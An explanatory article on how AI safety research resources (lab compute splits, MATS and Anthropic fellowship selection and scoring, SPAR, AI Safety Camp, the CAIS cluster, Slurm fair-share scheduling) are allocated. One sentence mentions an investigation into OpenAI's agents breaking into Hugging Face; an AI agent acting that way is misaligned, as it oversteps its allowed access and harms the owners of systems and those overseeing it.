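# How compute, fellowships and training places are shared out in AI safety research

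## What is being shared out, and why is there not enough of it?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train models, test them for dangerous abilities and examine their internal workings. To do this they need computing time, an income and, early in their careers, an experienced supervisor. Demand for all three exceeds supply, so someone has to decide who gets them.

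A *pool* is the fixed stock of one such resource that an allocator (a laboratory, government body, foundation or training programme) has to divide in one round. The allocator usually chooses among people or projects, but those choices also determine how much goes to each country and each *research area*. A research area is a recognised line of safety work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), evaluations, oversight or governance.

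### Compute, credits, stipends and mentors

Research compute is usually measured in *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Graphics processors do most of the arithmetic behind modern AI models, and institutions buy or rent them in clusters that many researchers share. A cluster of 100 processors supplies 72,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Idle hours cannot be saved for later, which is one reason clusters need rules about who goes first. AI companies own or lease the largest clusters, while universities, governments and a few non-profits run smaller ones.

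Many safety researchers work with credits and never use a cluster. Credits are prepaid use of a cloud company's machines, or of a model that its developer hosts and makes available to outsiders through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another). The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the developer of the Claude models pays outsiders to do four months of research under its staff, runs largely this way. Anthropic tells applicants to expect to work with public APIs and open-source models.

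The same programme shows roughly what one researcher costs. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic advertised a weekly stipend of $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the dollar stipend at a little over $65,000 for the whole fellowship. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over four months, which is nearly as much as the stipend. MATS, a non-profit that places new researchers with established ones, offered less in summer 2026, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. Its compute budget works out at a little over $4,000 a month, so a MATS fellow has to plan smaller experiments than one at Anthropic.

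Mentors' time is harder to count. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor who proposed it. Many mentors have full-time research jobs, some at AI companies, so their employers strongly influence how much mentoring is available. A *place* is one funded seat, usually with a mentor, a stipend and a compute budget. A *stream* is a group of places under one mentor, or under a few mentors who share a research agenda.

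Places are plainly scarce. MATS accepts only about 4–7% of its applicants, though a low acceptance rate could also reflect a large number of unready applicants, and people who apply to several programmes lower the rate at each one. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, but Built In reports that the programme now also recruits for machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, so its places are no longer all in safety.

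### Who holds the money

Philanthropy pays for MATS and for much of the independent research around it. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's giving at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 across all causes, and their remaining wealth at about $21 billion, more than they have given away so far. Coefficient's public listings show roughly $400 million in AI safety grants for 2025.

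The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26% of OpenAI, has more to spend and a much shorter record. It plans to invest at least $1 billion this year, up from about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $1 billion also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes, and its AI resilience part includes biological threats and the protection of young users as well as the safety of models. Rough estimates put 2026 spending on AI safety alone at about $1 billion for Coefficient and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, but these are guesses from partial records.

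Government pools are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, created a fund called the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, bringing the fund to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with access to computing resources, so the fund could pay for about 27 projects at the top of that range.

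Much of the philanthropic money depends on the financial success of the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan projects $40 billion a year in future funding that depends on two stock-market listings, a hundred times Coefficient's listed AI safety grants for 2025.

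Anthropic has since gone public, but a listing does not remove the exposure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading laboratories lost something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, depends on AI. One commenter thought the loss might be tolerable because money for safety would also be worth much less if AI had stalled. That argument holds only if the technology stalls when share prices fall.

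### How a laboratory divides its compute

AI companies hold the largest stocks of compute, and safety research there has to compete for it with serving customers and with capability research, which makes models more powerful. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows the split unusually clearly. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and at most 27% of that went on serving paying customers. Free access to Claude took up to another $640 million, by the outlet's estimate. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, remained for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

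Its draft prospectus also did not state what it spends on safety research, but warned that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The closest thing to a figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three things laboratories should report publicly, including compute allocation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic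 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

One week is weak evidence for a longer period. If 6% held for the whole half-year and applied to the full $5.93 billion, this company's spending on safety compute would be about $350 million, not far below Coefficient's listed AI safety grants for all of 2025. Very little of that compute reaches anyone outside the company. So how a laboratory divides its own compute may affect the total amount of safety research more than most of the compute grants that foundations make.

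Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes up the question of who should give way if a laboratory is to do more safety research. The paper models a single laboratory during a "takeoff period" of 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At each moment the laboratory splits its compute into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, with

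x + s + i = 1.

Capability advances at a pace proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research. Halving that research's share of compute cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was, but delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the risk of catastrophe at every later moment by e^(−S). Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half proceeds at a rate proportional to the square root of the safety compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. A regulator picks the shares that minimise the chance of catastrophe while capping the services customers lose and limiting any delay to 12 months.

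Extra compute for safety research can come from customer service or from capability research. If it comes from customer service, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety knowledge then has longer to accumulate before each more dangerous level, but the world is also exposed to the risks of each level for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. Gan compares the two options by the services customers lose, and asks which removes more risk per unit of loss.

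The baseline assumes that compute is initially split 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. With that split, customers are the cheaper source of compute if they could use more than 63.5% of the total after the period ends, and capability research is cheaper if they could use less. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source no matter how much customers could use later.

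Gan compares that 64% with Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come out of capability research. The 73% includes free users, as Gan acknowledges. Removing them, using Tom's Hardware's estimate, lowers the figure to 66%, which is much closer to the threshold and still includes some safety work and the company's everyday internal use of Claude. The conclusion also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Changing that assumption moves the 63.5% threshold to anywhere from 36.5% to well over 100%. The risk figures are also conditional, because they start from a 75% probability of catastrophe, a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Raising the safety share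 to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers that probability to 58%, and using more of that compute early lowers it to 51%.

Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent systems, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no figure for safety compute.

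### Which shortage binds?

Suppose a training programme has stipends for 100 fellows and enough mentors for 60. It can fill 60 places, and a donor who pays for ten more stipends adds nothing. Mentors are the *binding constraint*, the resource whose shortage limits output. If each place needs one stipend, one compute budget and one mentor's slot, then

places = min(stipends, compute budgets, mentor slots).

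The *marginal value* of a resource is the benefit from one more unit of it. Here, another stipend adds nothing, while another mentor's slot adds one place. If the programme has compute budgets for 80 fellows, each of the next 20 slots adds a place, after which compute becomes the limit and another mentor adds nothing. At Anthropic's rates of roughly $125,000 per fellow for a stipend and compute together, an allocator who had funded all 100 places in full would have $5 million unused, because 40 of those places would have no mentor.

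The formula describes a single round fairly well, but it is a poor description of a decade because real programmes have more flexibility than it assumes. Money can buy compute, and over a year or two it can also buy mentoring, by paying senior people to supervise or by keeping promising fellows on until they can take students of their own. A mentor can also take on more fellows by giving each one less attention.

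People in the field disagree about which resource most limits it now. MATS describes AI safety as short of talent, and the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, seems to agree. In *Project Tailwind*, it calls for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives and describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", so it probably does not regard money as the main obstacle.

Evidence suggests that compute is scarce too. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds the compute it has, so its safety researchers use GPU-hours that it could otherwise sell. The shortage extends beyond Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Researchers outside the laboratories buy compute from the same market.

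At least one pool was short of money. When OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, it said the grant would simply increase the number of vetted projects the fund could support, so reviewers were willing to back more projects than the fund could afford.

None of this evidence measures marginal value directly, and most of it comes from organisations with an interest in the answer. The claims also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different pools of resources. A laboratory with plenty of cash can be short of processors, while a government fund with good applicants is short of cash. The claim about talent needs the most care, because a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants has no shortage of people who want to do the work. The shortage seems to be of people who can already lead it, as mentors or founders, and extra stipends for beginners will ease that only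 after some years.

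## How do fellowship programmes decide who gets a place?

Most fellowship programmes choose mentors or projects before they choose fellows. Each mentor brings a research agenda and takes a certain number of fellows, so a programme has divided most of its places among research areas before any fellow applies. MATS has published more than most programmes about how it chooses mentors and fellows.

### Choosing the mentors

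In winter 2023–24 MATS's executives picked the mentors themselves. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, say they wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that would still be worth having if some of the agendas failed. The value of a portfolio like this depends on the combination. If v(M) is the expected reduction in risk from a set of mentors M, then adding a mentor m is worth

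v(M ∪ {m}) − v(M),

and the answer changes with who is already in M. A fifth mentor on the same agenda may add very little, while one whose methods complement the others' may add more than he or she would alone.

MATS relied on judgement rather than calculation. It asked how much a research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might open up a new line of research. It also considered the applicant's experience, what they would do without MATS, and how supporting them would shape the wider field. The effect on the field mattered because a cohort of about 60 was joining about 500 technical researchers, so many similar choices could shift the field without anyone intending it.

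MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted that winter. The executives gave each slot to the mentor for whom one more fellow would add the most, up to the number that mentor had asked for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced mentor's first five fellows are worth 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4 points, and a new mentor's first fellow is worth 5. The experienced mentor gets the first four slots, and the new mentor gets the fifth. The rule favours established mentors until their groups become crowded, so it also favours the areas they work in.

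MATS's choice of stipend partly determined how many places it could offer. After surveying former fellows, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it take about 18 more people in a cohort of 63. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey couldn't reach people who had stayed away because of a low stipend.

The mentors covered ten research agendas, but 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability. MATS planned to reduce that dominance, support more governance mentors and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

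### The winter 2024–25 mentor round

A year later, 87 people applied to be mentors. They expected to take a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for 80. To help choose among the applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. These 12 came from safety non-profits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations. Most concentrated on applicants in fields they knew. All but one application had at least three reviewers, and the median was four.

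As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants whose average rating was 7 out of 10 or higher, taking into account how confident the advisors were and any conflicts of interest. It also accepted some applicants rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its panel still had biases. For certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. MATS chose the cut-offs partly to fill 80 places, so a 7 might not have been enough in a round with less money.

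The advisors also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have. MATS combined those recommendations with the ratings and, for returning mentors, with feedback from past fellows and its own research managers.

Interpretability made up a smaller share of the chosen mentors than of the mentor applicants, while evaluations and "oversight and control" (supervising AI systems and limiting the damage they could do) made up a larger share. Counted by fellows instead of mentors, the cohort leaned slightly more towards interpretability and less towards governance. An invented example shows how this can happen. If two interpretability mentors have four fellows each and eight other mentors have two each, interpretability has 20% of the mentors and 33% of the places. An allocator who wants a different mix of research areas therefore has to consider how many fellows each mentor gets, as well as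 which mentors are chosen.

The round also casts some doubt on the idea that mentors are the main shortage. Rocket and colleagues describe MATS as short of funding in winter 2023–24, but also quote its view that mentor time is the limiting constraint. A year later, would-be mentors were offering nearly three times as many slots as MATS could fill. This surprised one reader of MATS's public account, who had assumed that senior researchers were hard to recruit. MATS would have turned down some of the 87 whatever its budget, so the surplus of good mentoring was smaller than 143 slots. But some applicants rated between 5 and 7 missed out, and more money would probably have let MATS take several of them.

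Another reader objected that the advisors were anonymous. MATS had published statistics about them, such as how many worked in each field, but the reader thought these gave outsiders almost no basis for trusting the panel. MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisors without their consent, and that anonymity encourages honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention without a great record, and suggested letting advisors choose to go public, as some recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done. MATS later named some of the advisors for that round and for summer 2025.

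The objection has some force because the panels were so small. With four equally weighted ratings, one advisor who gives a 4 instead of an 8 lowers the average by a point, which is enough to move a mentor from 7.5 to below the usual acceptance line. The advisors' names at least let outsiders check whether anyone on the panel understood a given area, and MATS can publish them without revealing how anyone voted.

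MATS has since grown a good deal. By summer 2026 it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and in autumn it added tracks (its term for broad research areas) for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. It now has seven tracks. One of them, Empirical, covers interpretability, evaluations and much of the work on oversight, so the balance among those three depends on which streams MATS admits to that track.

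The choice of track also affects compute. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to $16,000 of compute a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others, including governance (*MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*). MATS's public guide for that round covers how it chooses fellows, and it is unclear whether the 7/10 rule for mentors still applies.

### From 2,200 applicants to about 120 offers

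MATS used to leave the choice of fellows almost entirely to mentors because it considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. For the winter 2026 round, MATS still asked people to fill in a general form and then apply separately to each stream.

That round had some central review, and summer 2026 was the first with fully central review. The details come from an unsigned MATS (2026) analysis, dated 10 May and prepared to help design the autumn round. About 2,200 people applied, describing their background and picking tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested suitable streams, though its suggestions were only advisory.

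In the second stage a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, part of the same analysis, gives the formula for the composite score C:

C = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

T = 0.50L + 0.30E + 0.20M

R is research skill, T is technical execution and S is soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (L), software engineering (E) and mathematics (M). Before R enters the formula, a multiplier adjusts it for how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams they want. Applicants with direct experience keep their full R score, those with adjacent experience keep 85% of it and those with distant experience keep 60%.

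A hypothetical applicant scores 8 out of ten for research skill, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 9 for software engineering, 7 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. Her technical score is 3.0 + 2.7 + 1.4 = 7.1. If her research experience is directly relevant, her composite is 4.0 + 2.485 + 0.9, or about 7.4. If the same research was in a distant field, her research mark falls from 8 to 4.8 and her composite to about 5.8. She would need perfect marks in everything else to make up the difference. The multiplier therefore strongly favours people who already work near an existing stream, and puts a good physicist who wants to change fields at a disadvantage.

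About 600 people on the empirical track advanced on this score. Across all tracks, 1,059 reached the third stage, so just over half of the applicants had left the process before the streams ranked anyone. The rest chose which streams to apply to, and each stream ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

One score has to serve streams with different priorities. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the streams open to empirical applicants into families and counts, for each family, the people ranked by at least one of its streams. A person could apply to several families, and one stream counts in both interpretability and control. The main families are listed below.

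| Family of streams | Streams | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |

The analysis then estimated how applicants' scores were related to their odds of being ranked by a stream. Among applicants with otherwise equal marks, those who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. For control and oversight streams the figure was about 1.2, and software engineering and soft skills counted for more. A remark in the same analysis that control streams weight mathematics strongly negatively doesn't match its own table. Oddly, evaluation streams tended to rank applicants with lower marks for soft skills, which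 may reflect the way soft skills were measured more than the streams' preferences.

Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite, so some applicants whom interpretability streams would have liked may have been rejected at the central stage. The estimates can't show how many, because they cover only people who passed that stage, and each is based on about 330 applicants and at most 60 rankings.

### Who got their first choice?

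Of the 108 people who accepted an offer in summer 2026, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The remaining 18 joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they hadn't submitted one. Among the 90 who joined a stream they had ranked, 73% got one of their top three.

These are good results for the people who got in, but they don't measure an applicant's chance of getting their first choice, because they leave out everyone who received no offer or turned one down. Some applicants may also have put a less popular stream first because they thought they would get in.

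For winter 2027, MATS says its final matching process uses rankings from both mentors and applicants, which can conflict. Suppose Ana prefers stream X and Ben prefers stream Y, but X's mentor prefers Ben and Y's mentor prefers Ana. If the process puts applicants first, Ana goes to X and Ben to Y. If it puts mentors first, they swap. Both results are stable, meaning that no fellow and mentor would both prefer each other to their current matches, so the organisers have to decide whose preferences take priority. With one place per stream, this decision affects who works on what but not how many fellows each research area gets.

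The analysis found that many people ended up with streams they hadn't marked at the first stage, and recommended making that early choice optional. Later rounds have moved in that direction, and applicants now pick only tracks at first. Those on the empirical track then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams, while the others choose streams straight away. Mentors in governance or biosecurity therefore see a less filtered set of applicants than interpretability mentors do.

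MATS also bans applicants from using language models unless a particular test allows it. The analysis found that reviewers were in effect penalising text that looked machine-written, and recommended an explicit policy. A ban is fairer than an unspoken penalty, but applicants whose answers a language model graded probably find it a little one-sided.

After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Because an extension lasts at least twice as long as the main programme, this second, much less competitive selection may allocate more researcher time than the first.

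### Programmes with other rules

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote programme that gives mentors much more freedom. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects. The organisers accept or reject project proposals but leave everything after that to the mentor, who writes the questions, picks the fellows and decides how many to take, including none if nobody is suitable.

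In autumn 2025, one SPAR project received 249 applications and another received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR cites this as a reason to apply to several projects, and it evaluates each application independently.

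The gain from extra applications is smaller than it would be if each had an independent chance of success. If everyone in the first group had sent two applications with equal, independent chances, someone sending six would get at least one acceptance about 34% of the time, and someone sending ten about 50%. The actual rate of 33% suggests that people rejected by one mentor tend to be rejected by others, or that extra applications go to projects that suit the applicant less well. Even so, the system favours people who have time to apply to many projects.

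AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme, also chooses projects first, and the successful project leads then recruit their own teams. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, for the 2026 edition, lists four criteria: how the project would make the world safer, whether the plan suits a remote team, what harm the project could do, and whether the proposed leader can carry it through. The organisers turn down projects that they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety. They comment on each proposal and judge only the revised version. This should help people who have good ideas but don't yet know how to write a proposal.

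The camp's topics depend heavily on its organisers. According to *Funding case*, one organiser was in charge of projects to stop or pause AI for the eleventh edition, and another was in charge of conceptual and technical research. In an appeal on the funding platform Manifund, the camp says its participants often work on neglected directions. The appeal was raising money, but the claim is plausible for campaigns against AI development, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists among its fellowship subjects.

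AI companies start from their own priorities. Anthropic wants work that fits its research priorities, and its mentors now cover areas including oversight, control, interpretability, security and model welfare. It values research ability over credentials and doesn't require a PhD or earlier publications. After admission, fellows' interests can also affect how much work each area gets, but they can choose only from projects pitched by mentors on the company's staff.

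Anthropic's mentors at MATS share one application, so an applicant is considered for all of them at once. Fellows spend about a week trying out projects, then submit their preferences and receive an assignment in the second week. They can also pitch their own projects.

The priority areas for OpenAI's new Safety Fellowship include evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI asks for references and puts research ability, technical judgement and execution ahead of specific credentials. The announcement does not set a share of places for any area, so OpenAI can adjust the mix to suit the applicants. But if privacy received fewer places, an outsider could not tell whether its applicants were weaker or OpenAI cared about it less.

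Programmes can also select people by trial. In winter 2023–24, one MATS mentor gave 30 people a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, and 10 went on to the main programme. A trial shows how people do research, which an application form can't, but the 20 who went no further also spent a month on it. Some of them presumably found the training worthwhile.

### What central review does to the mix of topics

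A programme with ten places might have six with interpretability mentors and four with governance mentors. If each mentor chooses separately and fills every place, the split is six to four however many people apply for each subject. If the programme instead admits the ten highest scorers and lets them choose their subject, the split depends on who applies and how the formula scores them, so if nine of the ten prefer interpretability, governance gets one place.

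MATS's system in summer 2026 lay between these, but much closer to the first. The central score decided who could apply to streams, and the streams still chose their own fellows. In the table, interpretability had about 76 applicants per stream and control and oversight had about 48, yet streams in each of the three large families ranked around five people on average. So extra demand for interpretability mostly made the competition harder and did little to add places. Anyone who wants to change the mix of subjects at MATS has to do it mainly by changing which mentors are chosen and how many slots each one gets. MATS uses judgement when it picks lower-rated mentors for diversity, and no area has a guaranteed minimum.

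The split is looser at SPAR, because mentors can take as many people as they like or none. A subject that attracts few good applicants can shrink even after the organisers have approved plenty of projects in it. Under SPAR's rules for mentors, senior researchers may propose anything within its scope, but junior graduate students and MATS alumni should stay close to what they already work on. This is a sensible check on competence, but a subject with few senior researchers will have trouble getting started.

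The main argument for central review is that it saves mentors time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of MATS's mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would otherwise go to their own projects. Many were also running demanding selection tests, and some wanted better coordination between streams. With a shared first stage, mentors don't each have to assess the same people. It also gives applicants a common standard, which matters when acceptance rates differ more than tenfold between mentors.

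If an applicant's central score is too low, every stream loses them, whereas an applicant misjudged by one mentor may still impress another when mentors review separately. If the score gives too little weight to a particular skill, the streams that need that skill lose most. Whether the score predicts good research at all is a separate question.

The MATS analysis proposes giving reviewers an additional advisory score for each family of streams, so that an interpretability mentor could see a score that gives mathematics its proper weight. This would help mentors compare the applicants who reach them, but it would not help those whom the common score had already eliminated unless MATS also used the separate scores to decide who advances.

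## How is shared computing time rationed?

Fellows at Anthropic and MATS each get a compute budget. Safety researchers at universities often share a cluster with other groups instead, and whoever runs it must decide who may use it and whose job runs next. A job is one piece of work, such as a training run, for which a user requests a certain number of GPUs. Staff decide who gets access, much as they would choose fellows. A program called a scheduler usually decides the order of jobs, because they arrive at all hours and staff don't want to order them by hand.

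### The Center for AI Safety cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, gives outside researchers free time on its computing cluster. It approves projects one at a time. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators and needs staff approval to add more. Approval normally lasts for one or two four-month periods, which end in early February, June and October, after the submission deadlines of three large machine-learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR). The lead researcher must report on the work at the end of each period to keep access. Teams that want more time apply again, and CAIS considers the new proposal and what they have already produced with the cluster. Because the periods end after conference deadlines, many teams have a paper to show, but the schedule is awkward for work that takes two years to produce results.

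Every project has to be about the safety of machine learning. CAIS excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on ordinary tasks, including work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. AI Safety Camp has a looser rule, rejecting projects that advance capabilities more than safety. The camp might accept a project that improved a medical chatbot's general reasoning to stop it making dangerous mistakes, but CAIS would not. CAIS particularly favours work on transparency and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave), so its admission decisions also affect which research areas get compute.

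The rules are more generous once a project is approved, with no limit on its GPUs or GPU-hours. But jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and jobs that need many GPUs get lower priority. Early-career researchers and people on training programmes can typically use only some of the cluster's nodes (individual machines).

In 2025 CAIS listed 256 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, which together supply about 737,000 GPU-hours in 120 days. CAIS's *About us* lists about 20 research labs on the cluster. An equal split would give each lab roughly 37,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep about 13 GPUs running for the whole period. The cluster's present size is uncertain. A sample session in CAIS's *GPU jobs* guide shows an H100, a newer and faster model, so some of the hardware has probably changed, but the guide doesn't include a new total.

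Getting access has been difficult. CAIS at one point closed its application form, which was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. In 2025 it accepted new outside applicants only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. *Getting Started*, part of CAIS's user guide as it stood in July 2026, tells lead researchers to contact an administrator and doesn't mention Schmidt Sciences, so it is unclear whether the restriction still applies.

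Relying on another funder's choices saves CAIS from repeating the review. But Schmidt's grantees may need the help less than others. Schmidt's 2026 call offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, according to the listing site Granted AI, and applicants could ask for compute funding or for time on Schmidt's own computing resources. Under the 2025 rule, a researcher whom Schmidt had turned down could not get GPUs from CAIS either. If the two organisations reviewed applications separately, one could correct the other's mistakes.

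### How fair-share scheduling works

CAIS's cluster runs Slurm, an open-source scheduler. According to CAIS's *What is Slurm?*, a job's priority depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much its group has used the cluster compared with other groups. Slurm's term for the last factor is "fair share". CAIS does not say which fair-share formula it uses. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, from the company that develops Slurm, gives the classic one:

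F = 2^(−U/S)

A group's score depends on S, the fraction of the cluster it is entitled to, and U, its fraction of recent use. A group entitled to 10% scores 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used 10% and 0.25 if it has used 20%. A group entitled to 50% would score about 0.76 after using 20%. A higher score moves a group's jobs up the queue, but a group with a low score can still run jobs if nobody else wants the GPUs.

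Past usage counts for less over time, at a rate the administrators choose. Suppose they set a half-life of one week and the cluster stays equally busy. If the group that used 20% now stops, its usage counts as 10% after a week and 5% after two, and its score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to about 0.71. A group that needs a lot of compute in May can prepare by using little in April, provided the other groups don't all do the same.

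Fair share is only one part of a job's priority. SchedMD's *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019) gives the total as a weighted sum in which each factor runs from 0 to 1. A simplified version with three factors is

priority = w₁ × waiting time + w₂ × fair share + w₃ × job size,

where the administrators choose the weights. Suppose fair share has a weight of 2,000 and waiting time a weight of 1,000, and the waiting factor climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over ten days. A group with a fair-share score of 0.25 then starts 500 points behind a group with a score of 0.5. Waiting earns a job 100 points a day, so the first group's job has to wait five days longer than an equally large job from the second group to draw level. If the administrators double the weight on waiting time, the gap falls to two and a half days. With a very large weight on waiting time, the system becomes close to first come, first served.

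If fair share decides the order and every group always has work waiting, each group's usage settles at its entitlement. If three groups are entitled to 50%, 30% and 20% and the largest goes away for a few months, the other two take over its time and settle at 60% and 40%, twice their entitlements, with a score of 0.25 each. When the largest group returns, its old usage counts for little, so its score is close to 1 and its jobs go to the front of the queue. It still has to wait for running jobs to finish, unless the cluster allows some jobs to interrupt others. A limit on job length keeps that wait short.

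The classic formula can also lower one person's score because of a colleague's usage. In SchedMD's worked example, two users share an account entitled to 10% of a machine. One has used 25% of the whole machine, and the other, who has never run anything, scores only 0.125. A user outside that account who has used exactly their allotted amount scores 0.5. This puts a new student in a busy lab at a disadvantage, but without some such rule a lab could get more than its share by adding users. Since version 19.05, Slurm has instead used Fair Tree by default, which ranks accounts before it ranks the users within them.

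Neither method depends on how useful a job is. Cluster managers who want to favour the most valuable research have to do so by choosing whom to admit, making exceptions or setting the size of each group's entitlement.

### Who sets the shares?

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has published how it divided entitlements to its cluster for the 2024–25 academic year. The institute's directors and investigators, together with associate faculty who had helped pay for the hardware, were entitled to 70%. The rest was split among associate faculty who had not contributed (6%), research fellows (11%), graduate student fellows (12%) and undergraduates in certain research programmes (1%).

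These shares depend on a person's position and contribution, so a strong project by a graduate student gets a smaller share than a weak one by an investigator. A safety cluster could assign shares to research areas instead, but it would then have to decide how much each area deserves, which is harder than determining a person's position.

Kempner also lets its faculty buy a larger share. The minimum contribution is $300,000, payable over three years, and a professor who pays for 5% of a year's purchase gets a credit equal to 5% of the computing power bought that year. Contributors do not move to the front of the queue, because that would prevent other people from using the GPUs. They can exceed their entitlement when demand from others is low, which they could not do with a few machines of their own. TU Delft's *Policies & Usage Guidelines* makes the same case for pooling hardware from different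 labs, since a shared cluster can run larger jobs and is idle less often.

### Allocations by proposal

Before a project starts, large public computing centres usually decide how much computing time it may use. A team submits a proposal with an estimate of its needs, and reviewers approve some or all of it. For example, a run on eight GPUs for 48 hours uses 384 GPU-hours, so an allocation of 20,000 GPU-hours is enough for 52 such runs.

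The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) allocates resources to projects in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a partnership with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors that had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Since the partners supply the machines, data and models, NAIRR has to decide whether each project deserves support and also match it to something a partner has offered.

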